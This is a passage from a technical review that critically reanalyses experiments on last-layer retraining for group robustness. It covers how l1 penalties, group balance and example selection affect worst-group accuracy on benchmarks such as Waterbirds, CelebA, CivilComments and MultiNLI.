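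The evidence from ImageNet suggests the opposite. Wong and colleagues showed annotators the images that most activated a neuron and asked whether the images shared a pattern and, if so, whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Annotators recognised a pattern more often for the sparse layer's neurons than for the dense layer's, but placed a smaller fraction of those patterns in the surroundings. The remaining spurious patterns could still change predictions. For example, adding a chain-link fence to an image could make the sparse classifier predict "ballplayer".

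They also followed the order in which neurons entered the layer as the penalty weakened. The first to enter, under the strongest penalty, seemed to match the object better than later ones. This impression comes from looking at a few classes, with no group labels to check it against. But the entry rule predicts this order if the object is the best predictor of the label, as it probably is for most ImageNet classes. In that case, a strong penalty on ordinary data favours core features, the opposite of what RAD needs.

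## Experiments that remove or replace the penalty

The most direct way to find out what the l1 penalty does is to remove or replace it and keep everything else the same. Kirichenko and colleagues removed it from DFR, which balances the groups. Stromberg and colleagues replaced it with an l2 penalty in both fits of RAD-UW, which starts from unbalanced data.

### DFR without the l1 penalty

Kirichenko and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

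| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| DFR without the l1 penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Most of DFR's improvement remains without the penalty. Retraining on balanced data without it gives 39.1 of the 41.4 points gained on CelebA and 12.8 of the 18.0 on Waterbirds. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation that DFR works because the network has already learned core features and its last layer only needs to weight them differently.

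The penalty adds the other 5.2 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain is more convincing because it amounts to about 33 of the 642 test images in a waterbird group, and the results vary by less than half a point between runs. On CelebA, the gain amounts to four of the 180 blond men, and DFR's standard deviation between runs is 1.1 points.

Kirichenko and colleagues write only that they ran DFR "without" l1 regularisation. This wording suggests they used no penalty, but they may have compared l1 with a fixed l2 penalty, because scikit-learn's logistic regression applies an l2 penalty with C = 1 by default.

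When a classifier can fit every retraining example, training without a penalty tends towards the fit with the smallest weights, so it behaves roughly like training with a very weak l2 penalty.

The experiment compares an l1 penalty tuned over seven strengths with an untuned alternative. A tuned l2 penalty might have made up some or all of the difference. The result is good evidence that shrinking the weights helps, but we can't tell from it whether setting weights to exactly zero helps.

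This experiment also doesn't show which features the penalty removed. Removing noise should raise accuracy in every group, while removing backgrounds should raise it in the minority groups and probably lower it a little in the majority groups, where the background helps. Kirichenko and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, which could rise in either case.

The penalty helped DFR more on Waterbirds, where there are nearly four features per retraining image, than on CelebA, where there are fewer than three. This is weak evidence for the noise explanation, because it comes from only two datasets, which also differ in many other ways.

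### Replacing l1 with l2 in RAD-UW

RAD-UW fits an identification model and then a final classifier, and either fit can use an l1 or an l2 penalty. Stromberg and colleagues tried all four combinations and measured worst-group accuracy (in %):

| Identification model | Final classifier | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | l1 | 94.06 | 92.52 | 83.51 | 81.57 |
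| l1 | l2 | 93.89 | 89.53 | 82.59 | 74.97 |
| l2 | l1 | 94.04 | 92.18 | 68.39 | 51.17 |
| l2 | l2 | 93.86 | 90.98 | 64.28 | 53.00 |

They left out MultiNLI and gave no standard deviations. They also don't say which l2 penalty strengths they tried for the identification model. That matters because the same λ can be strong for one penalty and weak for the other.

Stromberg and colleagues conclude that the penalty on the final classifier has "only a small impact" and that the penalty on the identification model matters more. This is right for CelebA and CivilComments, but on Waterbirds the final penalty matters more. Changing the final penalty from l1 to l2 loses 3.0 points if the identification model uses l1 and 1.2 points if it uses l2. Changing the identification penalty loses 0.3 points in one case and gains 1.5 in the other.

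The Waterbirds column comes close to the l2 comparison that the DFR experiment lacks. The final classifier is trained on about 600 images with 2,048 features, and the background carries no information about the bird. Here l1 beats l2 by 1.2 to 3.0 points, or 8 to 19 images in a waterbird group. So sparsity may help a little when examples are scarce, as we would expect from Ng's theory. The advantage is smaller than the 5.2 points that Kirichenko and colleagues lost by dropping l1, perhaps because an l2 penalty provides some of the same benefit. But the two papers are only loosely comparable, because RAD-UW weights the loss and doesn't average several fits.

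On Coloured MNIST, with about 7,500 images, the choice of final penalty changes the result by only 0.2 points.

### Do the large drops come from spurious features?

Changing the identification model's penalty from l1 to l2, while keeping l1 in the final fit, lowers worst-group accuracy by 15.1 points on CelebA and by 30.4 on CivilComments. These drops are far too large to be chance, so the kind of penalty affects RAD-UW's accuracy on those datasets. Stromberg and colleagues treat the table as a test of their intuition about spurious features, but that reading is right only if the l1 identification model does better because it relies more on gender or on mentions of identity.

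Two simpler ways of retraining the last layer, which Stromberg and colleagues also ran, help to check this. One uses no loss weights. The other ignores groups and weights each class by the inverse of its share of the data. Both have an l1 penalty, as do the final classifiers in the two RAD-UW rows (all in %):

| Retraining method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
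| No loss weights | 91.81 | 87.35 | 44.28 | 58.59 |
| Class weights only | 91.94 | 91.40 | 73.89 | 81.50 |
| RAD-UW, l1 identification | 94.06 | 92.52 | 83.51 | 81.57 |
| RAD-UW, l2 identification | 94.04 | 92.18 | 68.39 | 51.17 |

Waterbirds can't test the claim because the backgrounds in its retraining data are balanced. The tiny difference between l1 and l2 on this dataset is therefore not evidence either way.

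**CivilComments** has a strong class imbalance and only a weak link between identity and toxicity. In the validation set, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so the best guess from identity alone is always "not toxic". An identification model that used only the spurious feature would misclassify every toxic comment, and so would a model that used no features. In both cases RAD would mark only the toxic comments, which are the rarer class.

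The scores fit that explanation. RAD-UW with l1 reaches 81.57%, and class weights alone reach 81.50%. Weighting the two classes equally means multiplying the weight of toxic comments by about 7.9, well inside the range of 4 to 10 that Stromberg and colleagues searched for RAD's factor c. This doesn't prove that RAD marked only toxic comments, because retraining with the true group labels also gives about 81%, and several different weightings may reach the same ceiling. But these scores are no evidence that the l1 model found anything beyond the rare class.

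The 30-point drop is also due in large part to the l2 version's poor result. That version reaches 51.17%, which is worse than retraining with no loss weights, so upweighting the l2 model's errors was harmful. This may be because those errors included many civil comments that resemble toxic ones, and upweighting them cancelled the benefit of upweighting the toxic comments.

On CelebA, RAD-UW with l1 beats class weights by 9.6 points, a result that is harder to dismiss. But the two methods differ in how large the weights are as well as in which examples get them. Class weighting counts each blond person 5.5 times as much as each non-blond person. RAD-UW counts each marked example 20 to 40 times, with the factor tuned for worst-group accuracy.

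We can partly infer which group is worst for each method from its score. The test set has 180 blond men, so their accuracy changes in steps of 0.56 points. Class weights score 73.89% in every run, which is 133 of 180, so blond men are almost certainly the worst group there. RAD-UW averages 83.51% with a reported standard deviation of 0.02. Blond men alone can't produce that, because the nearest accuracies they can have are 83.33% and 83.89%, so a larger group must be the worst one in at least some runs. That group is probably non-blond women, since a heavy weight on blond people makes the classifier call more women blond.

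Giving blond people more weight would thus probably have raised the worst-group accuracy of class weighting. RAD-UW, with its tuned factor, seems to have given them more weight than class weighting did. If Stromberg and colleagues had tuned the class weight in the same way, the 9.6-point lead would probably have shrunk, but we can't tell by how much.

**Coloured MNIST** is the best of the four datasets for testing the claim, and the one where a strong l1 penalty has the best chance of selecting the spurious feature. The two classes are almost equal in size, so marking one whole class would not help, and colour has a correlation of 0.80 with the label. RAD-UW gains about 2.2 points there over retraining with no loss weights, so its marks must contain useful information about the minority. But it gains the same amount with l2 as with l1. Worst-group accuracy may not be sensitive enough to show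 a difference, since even retraining with the true group labels raises it to 95.7% at most.

### Why Coloured MNIST needed only a small penalty

Stromberg and colleagues say that a small penalty is enough because the link between colour and label is easy to learn. An earlier search suggests the method needs hardly any penalty on this dataset. In the February 2024 version of the paper, they tried only λ_ID values from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The published range is 0.01 to 10, at least a hundred times higher. RAD-UW scored 94.3% in the earlier version and 94.1% in the published one. They changed other settings too, but such a large change in the penalty evidently had little effect on the score.

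This makes sense if the identification model relies on colour even without the penalty. In the earlier two-feature example with a strong spurious correlation, a classifier with no penalty misclassified 89% of the minority. Memorisation is also less of a risk here, because it is hard to fit every exception to the colour rule with 7,500 images and six epochs of training.

Too large a penalty would be harmful, because RAD would then mark one whole class. With a mean loss and standardised features, this happens at the exact minimum of the penalised loss once λ exceeds 0.5. Eleven of the 20 values in the published range are below 0.5, so the range looks sensible for a mean loss.

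### How strong the penalty was on the other datasets

On the other datasets, the published values of λ_ID start at 1,000. Values that large could be reasonable on CelebA only if Stromberg and colleagues summed the loss over all the retraining images.

The first version of the paper is less ambiguous, because its search on CelebA covered only penalty strengths from 100,000 to 10,000,000. Even if the loss was a sum over the roughly 9,900 images, raising the weight on one standardised feature from zero could lower it at a rate of at most about 3,600, far below 100,000. So every weight would be zero at the exact minimum, whether the loss was a sum or a mean. (Features with a much larger scale could keep nonzero weights, but that scale would be unusual for a ResNet-50.) RAD-UW still reached 83.7% in that version, about the same as the published 83.5%.

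This has two possible explanations. The identification model may have classified everyone as "not blond", so RAD marked all the blond people. Or training may have stopped far from the minimum, so the errors depended on the starting weights and the number of steps. In both cases, the good CelebA result would not come from a penalty that kept gender and dropped hair colour according to the entry rule.

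The l2 result complicates the first explanation, because final accuracy was 15 points lower with l2 than with l1. A very strong l2 penalty would also make the weights too small to affect any prediction, so RAD would mark the same blond people and final accuracy would be the same as with l1. The l1 and l2 models therefore can't both have given everyone the same answer. Perhaps the l2 penalties were much weaker in practice.

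Training may well have stopped early. Stromberg and colleagues train the CelebA identification model for six epochs with AdamW, using a learning rate that starts at 0.00001 and then falls. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient is. If each step uses 32 images, there are about 1,870 steps, and a weight can move by about 0.01 in total.

That is a short distance compared with the usual starting weights. PyTorch, which they use for this model, by default starts the weights of a layer with 2,048 inputs at random values between −0.022 and 0.022. With that default, about half of the weights could not reach zero by the end of training, even with an enormous penalty. With a mean loss and λ_ID of at least 1,000, the penalty would also outweigh the loss so heavily that the data would barely influence the direction of each step. The weights that stayed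 large would mostly be those that started large by chance.

These figures depend on the default starting weights and on an assumed batch size. Smaller batches would allow more movement. Weight decay at these settings shrinks each weight by about one part in 100 million per step, so it is not a serious confound over a few thousand steps.

The published paper doesn't give the identification model's batch size, starting weights or loss scaling, or the values of λ_ID that the search selected. The exact code used to produce the published table would show most of these details. Until someone checks it, we don't know whether the l1 identification model on CelebA and CivilComments was a sparse classifier, a constant one or a barely trained one.

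The range that Stromberg and colleagues print for the inverse of λ_ID, 0.0000001 to 0.001, could also be a misprint. If those numbers were λ_ID itself, the penalty would be very weak on a mean loss. But it would then be weaker than the penalty on Coloured MNIST, which would contradict their remark that Coloured MNIST needs only a small penalty.

### What a more direct test would measure

Final accuracy is only an indirect test of the claim about feature selection, because it also depends on the factor c and on the second fit. Two measurements on the identification model would be much more informative.

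One is the share of marked examples that really belong to the minority, together with the share of the minority that RAD marks. The benchmarks already have the group labels needed to calculate both. The results should be compared with what RAD would get by marking a whole class:

| Retraining data | Minority group | Share of all examples | Share of marks if RAD marks one whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
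| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | Digits with the unusual colour | 9.9% | About 10% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments with no identity | 4.7% | 42% |

Marking every blond person in CelebA would include all the blond men and make them more than six times as common among the marks as in the data. That could look like successful detection of the minority, even though the model would not use gender at all. A model that relies on gender in a useful way should have more than 6% blond men among its marks. On Coloured MNIST, a model that used only colour would get 100% and a constant model would get 10%, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

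For a fair comparison of l1 with l2, both identification models should also make the same number of errors. Otherwise one could do better just because it marks more examples.

The other useful measurement is which neurons get large weights. For each of these neurons, researchers could calculate the correlation with the spurious attribute within each class, so that the link between attribute and label doesn't affect the result. Since one neuron can cancel another's response, researchers should also change the spurious feature in the input, for example by recolouring a digit, and see how often the model's prediction changes.

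Stromberg and colleagues report neither measurement, but there is some evidence of the first kind for a related method. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023, *Towards last-layer retraining for group robustness with fewer annotations*) build a retraining set from examples that a model misclassifies or on which models disagree. They found that choosing examples by disagreement increases the share of examples from the worst group. According to Stromberg and colleagues, that method regularises its identification models by stopping training early or randomly dropping weights, so we can't infer from this finding what an l1 penalty would select.

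## Experiments that change the balance of the retraining data

Without the l1 penalty, DFR keeps most of its advantage over standard training. The remaining advantage could come from balancing the groups, from refitting the last layer on examples the network has never seen, or both. We need experiments that separate these two changes to find out how much balance contributes.

### Balanced data and new data

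Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with two variants that take their balanced retraining data from the training set. In one, the network had already trained on all of those examples. The other is the earlier experiment in which the network trained without the minority groups. The worst-group accuracies (in %) were:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
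| Retraining on reused training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Retraining on training data, minority groups new to the network | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| DFR (validation data) | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR lowers average accuracy by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by about 4 to 5 points on the other datasets. Its worst-group accuracy is close to that of a method that trains the whole network to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group, and which needs group labels for the entire training set. That method's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments.

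Retraining on balanced data that the network has already seen gives most of DFR's gain on the two image datasets (15.3 of 18.0 points on Waterbirds and 33.8 of 41.4 on CelebA), but only 2.4 of 14.5 points on CivilComments.

On Waterbirds, retraining on the validation set may work better because it has 133 images of the rarest group, compared with 56 in the training set. The number of images can't explain the result on CelebA, where a balanced subset of the training set can have 5,548 images and DFR uses only 728. Kirichenko and colleagues also tuned the class weights when they reused training data, which should have helped that variant.

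The second variant is a good test of Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation that a network's features for a minority image change once it has trained on that image. Compared with reusing the data, removing the minority groups from the first stage raised worst-group accuracy by 8.3 points on CelebA and 8.5 on CivilComments, even though it deprived the network of useful examples. The gain on MultiNLI was smaller, and there was practically no difference on Waterbirds.

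### Balancing only the classes

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked whether the groups need to be balanced at all. They retrained the last layer on half of the validation set and balanced it in different ways (worst-group accuracy in %):

| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
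| Unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

The CivilComments scores are for the version with four groups.

Balancing the classes gives nearly all of the improvement on CivilComments and about 70% of it on CelebA. It has no effect on MultiNLI, where the classes were already equal in size. On Waterbirds, the backgrounds in the validation set are already balanced, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The last two rows are therefore the same experiment for Waterbirds, and their scores agree.

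On CelebA, balancing the classes makes gender a better predictor of hair colour. The correlation between them, calculated from the validation counts, rises from 0.32 to 0.48. Accuracy on blond men still improves, probably because the classifier no longer starts out biased towards "not blond". So class balancing can raise worst-group accuracy without weakening the spurious correlation, and a gain from it is not evidence that the new layer ignores gender.

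LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.4% on Waterbirds with balanced groups and a fixed l2 penalty, so the l1 penalty isn't necessary for a score at DFR's level, although DFR itself reached only 87.7% without it. They write that l1 and l2 performed similarly in their implementation, and suggest that this is because gradient training with an l1 penalty doesn't produce sparse weights. Stopping after a fixed number of gradient steps may also have limited how much their layer fit noise.

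The two papers disagree about how best to balance the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues got only 67.7% on CelebA when they kept the whole validation set and drew equally from each group during training. They credit DFR's 88.3% partly to discarding the surplus examples instead, but DFR also differed in its penalty, averaging and optimiser. LaBonte and colleagues changed only the balancing method and got 87.0% with equal sampling and 88.1% with discarding, so the large gap in the first comparison probably has a cause other than the balancing method.

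### How many minority examples are enough

LaBonte and colleagues then varied the amount of data from the worst-performing groups. On CelebA they started with 92 images from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. At 25%, for example, the retraining set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, along with 92 non-blond people of each gender. The total and the class balance stayed the same throughout. The worst-group accuracies (in %) were:

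| Worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| No retraining | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |

On CelebA, retraining on a class-balanced set with about two blond men beats the original network by 17 points. Adding the other 90 blond men gives a further 27.6 points, and more than half of that gain comes from the first 21. So a few minority examples help a lot, but group balance still matters.

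On CivilComments, the whole improvement comes from retraining on class-balanced data, and the number of worst-group comments makes no measurable difference. On MultiNLI, the total gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

On Waterbirds, the retraining set at the lowest setting was so small that it contained no minority images, and the new layer scored 19 points below the one it replaced.

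LaBonte and colleagues report that the first quarter of the worst-group data gives 67% of the improvement on average. But the values in their detailed results average 56% and range from 7% on Waterbirds to 95% on CivilComments, so the average isn't very informative.

### The "free lunch"

Validation sets often have group labels or a better balance than the training set. LaBonte and colleagues therefore also tried last-layer retraining with only ordinary training data. They trained the network on 95% of the training set, then retrained its last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes in both stages. They compared this with class-balanced training of the whole network on all the data.

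Holding back 5% of the training data for last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments and from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA. It made almost no difference on Waterbirds (72.6% and 72.4%) and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.4% to 64.4%. The paper calls this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data and no group labels, even for choosing hyperparameters.

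They claim an improvement on Waterbirds. One of their tables gives 77.4%, but that is the best result from four ways of splitting the data. With the 95/5 split, the Waterbirds result improved by just 1.2 points, and only when they added half of the validation set to the data.

LaBonte and colleagues couldn't explain why retraining on the 5% of the data they held back corrected the network's reliance on spurious features. That 5% had the same group imbalance as the other 95%, so retraining on it shouldn't have helped.

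### Changing the balance in both stages

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain why last-layer retraining can reduce reliance on the spurious feature. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class mean. The majority groups would dominate that mean and bias the original last layer. The features of new examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might find a maximum-margin classifier that relies less on the spurious feature.

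The measurements didn't support this. The features were still well spread out after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the retrained layer was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.

They then tested whether the balance of the retraining data was responsible. In each class, they set the ratio of minority to majority examples to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. They set this ratio separately for training the network and for retraining its last layer. They balanced the classes and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. They retrained by gradient descent with no explicit penalty and compared the result with standard training on the data from both stages combined.

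Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the data used to train the network, and it did harm when its data were worse balanced. Retraining at a given ratio also gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio, most strikingly on CivilComments. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small vision transformer in place of ResNet-50.

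This is good evidence that balance matters even without a penalty. But because the total is fixed, the share and the number of minority examples rise together, so their effects can't be separated. Raising the ratio from 0.05 to 1 gives the last layer about ten times as many minority examples, which would probably help even if the number of majority examples grew too.

Hill and colleagues also report that worst-group accuracies with and without retraining were strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one seems to compare five networks whose last layers were retrained at the same ratio. The paper lists one coefficient for each retraining ratio. A high correlation would then mean that networks trained on better-balanced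 data in the first stage still do better after retraining, which suggests that retraining doesn't completely undo the effect of a poor balance in that stage.

The definition of a minority group may explain why CelebA and MultiNLI behave differently. Hill and colleagues mark the smaller group within each class as the minority. On Waterbirds, the minorities are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so a lower ratio strengthens the link between background and bird. On CelebA, they are non-blond men and blond men. If Hill and colleagues applied the same ratio to both classes, men became rarer as the ratio fell, but gender did not predict hair colour at any ratio. The same problem arises on MultiNLI, where the minorities are the three groups with a negation word. The ratio would have changed the strength of the spurious correlation only on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

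This could also account for an exception on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. To explain the drop, Hill and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the best balance for MultiNLI has more majority than minority examples. But if negation was uninformative at every ratio, there was no spurious correlation to remove, and equalising the groups only replaced examples without negation words with examples that had them.

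Equal groups need not be optimal, because the theorem that supports them assumes that features vary equally within every group. The master's thesis *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), which draws on the same experiments, reports that features usually vary more within minority groups than within majority groups of the same class. This shows that the assumption fails on these benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why the majority would need extra weight on MultiNLI.

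### The free lunch reconsidered

Hill and colleagues also compared standard training and retraining at the benchmarks' natural group ratios. For Waterbirds, they held back a fifth of the training set. Without class balancing, retraining was either worse than standard training or within one standard deviation of it on each of the four datasets.

They argue that the free lunch came mostly from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing examples of the rare class more often. When the whole network is trained this way on CelebA or CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy can collapse as training goes on. Discarding surplus examples of the common class gives a much better baseline on CelebA, and last-layer retraining roughly matches it.

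Retraining still has a practical advantage, because it is less sensitive to how the classes are balanced. It could raise a network trained with a poor balancing method to about the level of one trained with the best method. In three cases on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining beat every version of standard training by at least one standard deviation. With 16 combinations of balancing methods on each dataset and only three runs of each, a few such results could be due to chance.

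Large gains seem to require new data as well as better balance. LaBonte and colleagues also tried class-balanced retraining on examples that the network had already trained on. This reached 61.9% on CivilComments, barely above the 60.2% without retraining, while held-out examples with the same class balance gave 77.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the new layer needed examples that the network had not already fitted. New data without better balance don't help much either.

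### Balance and penalty strength together

None of these experiments varies the balance and the penalty strength together. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned their l1 penalty only on balanced data, LaBonte and colleagues kept a fixed l2 penalty, and Hill and colleagues used no penalty. Two of Hill and colleagues' captions mention "the choice of regularization", but the plots compare balancing methods and group ratios. Zhang lists regularisation strength among the conditions analysed, but no caption in the thesis's list of figures describes such a comparison.

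The two factors probably interact. Stromberg and colleagues showed in *Thumb on the Scale* that the best loss weight depends on the number of features per example, and an l1 penalty reduces the number of features in use. The interaction could be large in Hill and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment. A fifth of the 56 waterbirds on land is about 11 images, so a retraining set with four equal groups would have only about 44 images for 2,048 features.

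We can use the earlier two-feature example, in which the spurious feature is the less noisy one, to predict what a combined experiment might find. With unlimited data and Hill and colleagues' five ratios, the worst-group accuracies are:

| Minority-to-majority ratio | Correlation between attribute and label | No penalty | l1 penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 19% | 2% |
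| 0.2 | 0.67 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 64% | 77% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 77% | 77% |

The same penalty hurts below a ratio of 0.2 and helps at 0.5, where the data are still imbalanced. At equal group sizes it makes no difference, because this example has no noise features to remove. If we swap the two features' strengths, the penalty keeps only the core feature at every ratio. An experiment that varied both the penalty strength and the group balance could therefore show which case a real network resembles. If the network's spurious features are stronger, the effect of a strong l1 penalty should change from harmful to helpful as the balance improves.

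CelebA could be a useful test if the minority groups were non-blond women and blond men. At a ratio of 0.05, gender's correlation with hair colour would then be 0.90, compared with 0.32 in the ordinary validation set. A strong l1 penalty would have a much better chance of selecting gender in that data than in the data RAD uses.

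## Comparisons of methods that retrain without group labels

RAD is useful only if the errors of a biased classifier help to train a robust one. Several other methods depend on the same condition but find their examples without an l1 penalty. If the penalty makes RAD's identification model unusually good at finding minority examples, RAD-UW should outperform these methods.

### Alternatives to the l1 penalty

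LaBonte and colleagues propose selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It picks 20, 100 or 500 examples from held-out data and continues training the original last layer on them for a few hundred steps, with balanced classes. The simplest version picks the examples on which the original network has the highest loss. Another uses the loss of a copy saved partway through training. Two other versions pick the examples on which the original network's predictions disagree most with those of the earlier copy, or with its own predictions under dropout, which randomly switches off part of the last layer.

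A simple model shows why disagreement between classifiers could identify minority examples. Suppose two classifiers use the same features, but one shifts a little weight from the core feature to the spurious one. Their scores for an example then differ in proportion to the gap between its core and spurious feature values. These values have the same sign in majority examples and opposite signs in minority examples, so the scores differ more for the minority, whichever classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

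A model's errors help identify minority-group examples only if the model relies on the spurious feature. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early-stopped network did better on the worst group than the fully trained one. RAD needs its l1 penalty to increase reliance on the spurious feature, but early stopping, which is also a form of regularisation, had the opposite effect here.

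Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, don't train an identification model at all. They train the network on 80% of the training set and retrain its last layer on the other 20% by minimising

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(w)+\lambda\lVert w-\hat w\rVert_2^2,\qquad \mu_i\propto\frac{e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, p̂_i is the probability the original network gave the correct class, n_{y_i} is the number of retraining examples in that class, and ŵ is the original last layer. The experimenter chooses γ and λ. At γ = 4.4, an example that the network got completely wrong counts about 81 times as much as one from the same class that it got completely right. On Waterbirds, this weighting gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. The penalty keeps the new layer close to the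 old one and does not tend to set the layer's weights to zero.

No value of γ comes close to balancing the groups on CelebA. Blond women outnumber blond men by 14 to 1 in the retraining data, and the network does badly enough on blond women that they take most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose balanced weights from the original predictions and the class labels, and it failed too. This is a good argument for a separate identification model, because one that relied more on gender could separate blond men from blond women better than the original predictions do.

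In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) retrain the last layer on only the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples in each class, discarding the rest instead of weighting them. They expect the high-loss examples to come mostly from the minority group and the low-loss ones from the majority. Assuming normally distributed scores, they prove that some pair of cut-offs balances the two groups if the minority's scores are more spread out, or if the groups' mean scores are far enough apart. They don't know where those cut-offs are, so they use the same k at both ends and tune it.

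An earlier version of this method worked less well when the spurious correlation was weaker. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) varied the share of Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird. At 95%, choosing examples by loss gave 86.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 67.5% for choosing at random among the correctly and incorrectly classified images. At 70%, choosing the misclassified images at random was better (84.7% against 79.7%), probably because many errors then have nothing to do with the background. RAD's marks should also become less reliable when the correlation is this weak.

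### How much the choice of examples matters

LaBonte and colleagues also ran SELF on randomly chosen examples. The worst-group accuracies (in %, with standard deviations over three runs) were:

| Examples used by SELF | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| Errors of the original network | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
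| Errors of an early copy | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 65.8 ± 7.6 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 5.2 | 68.7 ± 3.4 |
| Disagreement with an early copy | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |

Retraining on misclassified examples clearly beat retraining on random ones only on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds and CelebA the differences are within the spread between runs, and on CivilComments retraining on the errors did serious harm. After training on the errors selected from CivilComments, the last layer still classified only 0.4% of them correctly. Many of these comments may be mislabeled or too hard to classify with the frozen features.

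The share of minority examples among those picked for retraining is also a poor predictor of success. On CelebA, blond men made up 25% of the original network's errors but 2% of the examples chosen by disagreement with an early copy, and retraining on either set gave about the same worst-group accuracy (85% and 84%, respectively). On CivilComments, 51% of the errors came from the worst group, compared with 13% of the dropout disagreements, but retraining on the errors produced a much worse classifier.

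Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) reran SELF on CelebA with even fewer examples in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. They chose to fine-tune the error-based version on only two examples, and it reached 83.5%. RAD-UW gets the same score on CelebA, so that score is little evidence that RAD finds the blond men.

### RAD-UW against the alternatives

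Stromberg and colleagues compared RAD-UW with plain last-layer retraining and with their own implementation of SELF, using errors of the original network. The table adds the results that Qiu and colleagues report for their weighting method and that Ghaznavi and colleagues report for loss-based sampling, with k tuned on group labels (worst-group accuracy in %):

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
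|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 91.81 ± 0.08 | 87.35 ± 0.06 | 44.28 ± 0.50 | 58.59 ± 0.01 | 65.36 ± 0.35 |
| SELF (errors) | 92.04 ± 0.20 | 92.83 ± 0.49 | 83.48 ± 0.02 | 60.61 ± 0.04 | 64.02 ± 0.00 |
| RAD-UW | 94.06 ± 0.15 | 92.52 ± 0.00 | 83.51 ± 0.02 | 81.57 ± 0.03 | 68.53 ± 0.14 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | – | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 82.0 ± 0.5 | – | 73.4 ± 0.6 |
| Loss-based sampling | – | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | – | 75.1 ± 1.2 |

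(The last two methods have CivilComments results only for a version with different groups.)

RAD-UW beats plain retraining on every dataset, so marking errors helps. The evidence for the l1 penalty is much weaker. On CelebA, where a gender-based identification model should have the greatest advantage, all four methods that find examples automatically score between 82% and 85%. On MultiNLI, RAD-UW is about five points behind automatic feature reweighting, which uses the original network's predictions directly. These comparisons across papers are approximate, because the networks and the retraining data differ. For example, Qiu and colleagues retrain on part of the Waterbirds training set, where the background still predicts the bird.

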